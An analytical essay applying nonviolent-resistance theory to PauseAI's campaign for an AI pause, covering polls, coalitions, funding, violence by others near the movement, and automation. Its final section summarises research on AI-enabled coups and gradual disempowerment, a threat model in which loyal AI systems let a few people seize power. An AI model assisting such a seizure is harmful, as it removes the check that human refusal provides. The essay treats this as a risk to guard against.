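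Customers, including governments, provide AI companies with revenue. Da Rui and Fournes warn that the companies will become harder to restrict as their systems become more deeply embedded in public infrastructure and defence. This pillar may therefore be getting stronger. None of the campaigns in the strategy post involves asking customers to stop buying, perhaps because PauseAI does not want to seem hostile to technology in general.

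Companies also need governments' permission to operate, and campaigners have done the most work on governments. PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. In December 2025 PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent all MPs a memo, and drafted some of the speeches, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. These are shifts by individual politicians, and none has led to a pause.

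Pressure from politicians may have changed Google's behaviour on a smaller matter. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety testing report it had promised. PauseAI UK followed its June protest with an open letter that 60 policymakers signed. A couple of months later, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. Google may have planned to do this anyway, but a campaign would hope to see this sequence when a company cares about its standing with government.

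Communities that host data centres supply land, water and electricity, and other groups have taken the lead here. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that hundreds of people marched through London on 5 December to demand regulation and a halt to large-scale data centre expansion. PauseAI is more cautious. Da Rui and Fournes write that parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and they fear losing credibility if people see PauseAI as a rebel group too. The industry's efforts suggest that it takes local opposition seriously, but they don't show that any community has withdrawn its cooperation.

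### Allies, neutrals and opponents of a pause

The MEP Saskia Bricmont resembles the imagined MEP in PauseAI's strategy post. At the Brussels conference in February 2026, she agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. On the spectrum she would be a passive ally who might become active with that support.

PauseAI's answer is partly Activoice, an online tool that lets supporters send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Its first coordinated campaign, around the AI summit in India, involved 12 chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Politicians may otherwise hear little about AI. An Australian volunteer recalled a politician's staffer claiming that no constituent had ever raised it. But by Tilly's standard, an email that takes a minute is better evidence of numbers than of commitment. PauseAI has not reported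 whether Bricmont has done anything since, and asking for public support can also be a polite way to say no.

PauseAI's methods with unions and climate groups closely resemble the exercise Training for Change designed for moving allies. The organising guide suggests telling unions about job losses. Its sample letter to a climate group compares AI companies to fossil-fuel companies, mentions the energy used to train AI models, and ends by asking the group only to share PauseAI's details with its volunteers. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* applies the same approach to individuals, advising volunteers to invite people to join without trying to change what they are worried about. *Alliance Building Coalition Partners*, a project outline for pause campaigners, proposes a list of unions, environmental groups and artists who might sign a letter or join a meeting with officials. This list would fill in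 only the friendly side of a spectrum.

PauseAI's second coordinated campaign used worries about jobs to start conversations about catastrophic risk. The French chapter recruited six partner organisations, held demonstrations in three cities, and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. These figures show that some groups became active, but not how many unions or workers changed their view of a pause.

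Campaigners have also formed larger coalitions. In March 2026, unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations issued a joint declaration of principles on AI, according to the Future of Life Institute press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Irreplaceable listed National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March among its partners for the October walkout, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. These partners are active allies on a freeze, but they may have joined for quite different reasons. A campaign that maps them on a narrower question, such as a treaty to prevent human extinction, could find that some of them are neutral.

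The London march of February 2026 raised the same difficulty. PauseAI organised it with Pull The Plug, whose *Let People Control AI* focuses on present harms such as misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage. About 300 people marched from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Fournes told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

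Da Rui and Fournes write that at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms converged on a pause "of their own accord". That would mean they moved along the spectrum in a single afternoon. An attendee disputed this account in a comment under the post, recalling that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, without converging and probably without changing their minds. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The attendee, who supports PauseAI's work, also objected that its speaker had not mentioned the risk of extinction. Because the two accounts conflict and there was no survey before and after, there is little basis for saying that anyone moved along the spectrum.

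Campaigners have also tried to move their opponents. In *March Against the Machines*, its event page for the February march, PauseAI asked the heads of the top three AI companies to support a pause in principle, on condition that everyone else paused too and independent auditors checked. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the first success, because he had told an interviewer that he would support a pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. Campaigners can quote such statements to politicians. But the companies continue to train more capable models, so their words and actions would put them at different points on the spectrum.

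### PauseAI after October 2026

In its strategy post, PauseAI also appealed for funds and warned that its money would run out in October 2026. Fournes wrote in a later comment that a donation should add two months, and that PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers if funds did run short. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's money from the global organisation lasted only until the end of June, with nothing confirmed after that.

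PauseAI UK still organised another march in London on 21 November. Mills puts the crowd at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds. Miller had calculated earlier in the year that attendance at the group's protests was doubling roughly every seven months. If the higher figure is right, attendance had grown faster than that since February. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion held the data centre march under the name March Against the Machines, which the February event had also used. The November march shows that PauseAI could still bring people onto the streets after October, but not whether the global organisation can still pay its staff.

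## Do the tools suit a campaign to pause or ban advanced AI?

Even with secure funding, PauseAI would be using ideas suited to other opponents, mainly dictators and segregationists. The companies that build frontier AI compete with one another, make products many people like, and may eventually need far fewer people to operate.

### Support can pass to a rival

When the Serbian police refused to hold the roadblocks in 2000, Milošević had no other police force to send. Frontier AI, by contrast, has several developers, in the United States and China. A customer who gives up one company's model can switch to another's, and a company can replace a researcher who resigns with someone less worried. Even if every American developer lost the cooperation it needed, Chinese developers could carry on. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too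 fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

Da Rui and Fournes accept much of this, including that a unilateral pause is no long-term answer. They want a treaty that would ban training the most capable systems everywhere, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the highly centralised supply of AI chips would make a pause enforceable. A boycott of ChatGPT would probably send customers to Claude or Gemini, whereas a halt in sales of ASML's machines would eventually affect every company that needs more advanced chips. A pillars analysis for AI should therefore cover whether the opponent's rivals depend on the same pillar, a question Helvey had less reason to ask.

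A treaty would still need both the United States and China. PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. One reader of the strategy post guessed that a treaty was three times more likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but had no evidence for the figure. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia and Singapore, could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender. A founding director of PauseAI Australia originally put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15 per cent, and now thinks it is higher but still far below 50 per cent.

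Da Rui and Fournes point out that China added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework in 2025 and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings of catastrophe. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. China may be in much the same position as the American companies, worried about the technology but unwilling to fall behind.

Support withdrawn from one company can still matter if it changes what governments do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Either company could presumably replace his labour, but his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).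 International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed Andy Burnham's government to support international safeguards. The race is a good argument against relying on weakening companies one at a time, but a much weaker one against using defections to press for rules that bind them all.

### Agreement is wide but shallow

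Polls regularly find majorities for slowing AI down. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of 1,509 US adults favoured a temporary pause, 16 per cent opposed it and 17 per cent were unsure. The question, put to them in summer 2025, was about "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" and a pause lasting "until stronger regulations are in place". The wording probably raised support, because it attributed the idea to experts and mentioned no costs, such as losing ground to China. Nearly half of the supporters favoured the pause only "somewhat".

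Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a second survey, of 2,000 US adults that autumn, in which just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute has an interest in the result. It published the open letter that inspired PauseAI's name and had become PauseAI's largest single funder by April 2026, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

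More recent polls have found similar views. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said it was very important to compete with China. This suggests that the race argument persuades the public less than it persuades the president. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, so some people who agree with PauseAI about the pace may oppose a complete halt.

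Few US voters treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue. Nationwide, that is still a few million people, far more than have ever joined a protest about AI.

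People also worry about AI for different reasons. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but worry about people using AI to harm others was much greater. Someone who fears fraud or surveillance may count as a passive ally on regulation but have no opinion about a treaty on superintelligence.

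Coxon's resignation gave campaigners an unusual chance to turn concern into action. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes told people in AI safety to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians and joining protests. Less than two months later, after the US midterm elections, a Republican pollster found that 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of any issue offered. Mills (2026) reports this finding in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, but also reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centres.

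These votes were about a particular building nearby, and residents could make the decision themselves. Jain argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. A campaign for a treaty therefore needs smaller tasks along the way, such as writing to politicians and meeting them. One PauseAI Australia volunteer took about six hours to write a first email to a politician, so the chapter now shares sample emails and sends experienced members to meetings. A single letter from a Tasmanian volunteer led to the offer of a meeting.

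Da Rui and Fournes also expect personal contact to be more effective than publicity. They cite research by the sociologist Damon Centola on "complex contagion", which suggests that people take up costly or controversial behaviour only after several people they trust have done so. This may explain why news of a resignation can reach millions without producing many organisers. The finding also means PauseAI has to grow through friendships and workplaces, and it may not have enough time to do so.

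PauseAI's reputation may also put people off. A French commenter on the strategy post, whose organisation had found public support for slowing down or pausing, wondered why people seemed reluctant to associate with PauseAI. A Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence had attracted much more support. Fournes replied that the institute spent $17 million in 2024, while PauseAI had spent under $600,000 in three years. Reputation and spending could both explain the difference, and the totals alone cannot show how much each matters. For now, campaigners can quote the polls to politicians, but the polls do not show that voters would punish inaction.

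### A broad coalition may change the demand

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that trying to solve this problem with a mass movement would make matters worse. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes, but movements commit to particular demands and treat revisions as betrayal. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be demanding something unworkable. Leicht adds that, unlike road safety campaigners, who can see deaths falling, supporters of an AI safety movement cannot see the risk of extinction falling, so they have no agreed way to tell when to change course.

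To grow, the movement would also have to attract people worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. These concerns are easier to campaign on, and Leicht expects them to dominate the movement. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for "AI regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly because public opposition looked genuine. Leicht thinks the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured if funders had built a movement beforehand. Leicht expects opponents to blame moderate policy organisations for a movement's mistakes. Leicht instead recommends narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on legislation about child sexual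 abuse material.

The point about changing demands applies less to PauseAI than to groups that ask for transparency rules one year and computing thresholds the next, because a pause by treaty is a single demand that doesn't have to depend on a particular model. Leicht observes that the Leave campaign in Britain united people with very different motives around one policy. "Pause AI" could likewise win wide support but postpone difficult choices about which systems it covers and who gets an exemption.

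A commenter on PauseAI's strategy post passed on a related warning about co-option, in which a movement creates political will and more skilful politicians or companies then use it for their own ends. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the US government set up to restrain the railways but which the railways may have ended up using against competitors. AI companies might similarly win a place on the body that decides what research a treaty allows, and obtain an exemption for their own "safety" work.

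Another reader could not see how this would be worse than no regulation, since it would at least reduce the race. The first reader replied that it could entrench the leading companies or leave China alone in the lead. Neither has shown how likely capture is. The first reader still supports campaigning for a halt and treats capture as a risk to plan against.

Some AI safety researchers object to coalitions for a different reason. They think the measures that would help, such as negotiating an international pause with China or strictly limiting private ownership of AI chips, are so drastic that politicians will adopt them only if they understand the danger of superintelligence. Talking about present harms might draw many people to a march without improving politicians' understanding of that danger.

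The director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms or grievances. In response, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. If asked about data centres, its members try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

Fournes thinks PauseAI's demand helps protect it from drift, because a movement is harder to capture when everyone can see what it was for. To guard against drift, PauseAI also requires each chapter to accept a charter, shared public positions and a code of conduct, according to da Rui and Fournes. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them, and PauseAI can revoke a chapter's licence to use its name. When the post appeared, PauseAI was still bringing chapters' web domains and social media accounts under central control.

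These safeguards should help stop a chapter from campaigning on something else. They do much less to stop a legislature from adopting the word "pause" but writing weak rules, because neither the charter nor the licence binds anyone outside PauseAI. To prevent that, PauseAI relies on policy organisations to draft precise proposals and look for loopholes. Leicht's narrow groups would face the same difficulty, since a law on job losses or copyright can satisfy its supporters without limiting frontier AI.

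### Confrontation can drive allies away

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman reports that he had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute where he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and that he was still missing in April 2026.

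That month someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to smash the doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member of either group. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, and PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI also said it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence.

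People disagreed about the movement's responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology, and said ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent groups give people "something other than violence to do". All three could be partly right, because a movement can give most frightened people a peaceful outlet and still attract a few whom its warnings make more dangerous.

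It is hard to tell whether the violence drove away any of the movement's passive allies. About six months after the attack, nearly two-thirds of Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, but people can keep that opinion and decide to avoid groups that protest about it. Research on radical flanks in other movements has produced mixed results, and Leicht argues that moderates benefit only when the public can clearly tell them apart from radicals. That is difficult here because PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and overlapping histories. Both founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, removed them for wanting to break the law in protests.

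PauseAI later faced a similar problem with PauseAI US itself. Its strategy post described the two as distinct organisations, but one reader warned that they would share a reputation as long as they shared a name. Later in 2026, PauseAI's chief executive told supporters by email that PauseAI no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. The email said that the problem was people's actions, and that attacking their character was incompatible with PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence.

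Elmore says no polite way of condemning work at an AI company will satisfy the people who do it. In response to the split, some supporters argued that open condemnation widens the range of acceptable opinion and that a lasting halt may require AI research to become taboo. Others thought PauseAI was right to leave but gave a poor reason, because judging someone's character is not a form of violence. But one person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Campaigners fear that another group's tone will keep sympathisers passive in this way, though this is only one case.

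The disagreement became sharpest over accountability. Elmore has invoked the Nuremberg trials when writing about what should happen to AI developers after a disaster. Critics replied that this gives safety researchers at the companies a reason to stop cooperating with campaigners, and everyone there a reason to fight a pause. Helvey's dossiers on torturers show that his approach allows campaigners to hold particular people responsible, as long as the institution's other members do not feel threatened.

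PauseAI could not settle any of this through its charter, which applies only to its own chapters. Some people discussing the break suggested that PauseAI change its name. If outsiders cannot tell two organisations apart, a campaign has to consider reactions to both when it places groups on a spectrum of allies.

### Automation could remove the need for consent

Sharp's theory depends on rulers needing people's cooperation. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have served their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, states' incentive to serve citizens could weaken, even if nobody plans it and no AI system seizes power. In Helvey's example, a government with nationalised oil has little to fear from a tax strike. A state that earned most of its revenue from automated industry would have even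 less to fear.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the idea to a deliberate seizure of power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can defeat them by refusing. A leader with enough loyal AI systems would need fewer people. The paper recommends safeguards that stop AI systems from assisting in a coup, so that they would refuse in some of the cases where Sharp expected the people they replaced to refuse.

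The staff pillar would probably weaken first inside AI companies, because much of the work is done on computers, where AI can take over without robots, and the companies are trying to automate their own research. A strike by programmers would matter less each year. Resignations might keep their political value for longer, since the force of Coxon's letter came from what an insider knew and was willing to say publicly. That value would also fade if very few people still worked closely enough with the systems to know what was happening.

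Civil servants who process forms would be vulnerable for the same reason as programmers. Police and soldiers do more physical work, so replacing most of them would take longer, though surveillance software could reduce the number needed before then. Customers would keep some influence as long as companies needed their money, but a consumer boycott would have little effect on a company that sold mainly to governments and other firms.

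Chip supply might be the longest-lasting source of leverage. Making advanced chips takes specialised factories, machines from very few suppliers and years of construction, so a company cannot get round a refusal by running more software. Communities that host data centres would also keep leverage that does not depend on their labour. After a blockade, however, more efficient methods could get more out of the chips already in use. Control over supply is therefore better suited to stopping further growth, which a pause requires, than to undoing what companies have already built.

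A campaign can still use the pillars now, while companies need staff, chips and permission, but its time to do so is limited. Automation would make governments more dependent on the companies they might want to restrict, while weakening the people pressing for restrictions. Laws and treaties that took effect before then could preserve some of those people's influence, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation would have less reason to keep those laws and treaties.
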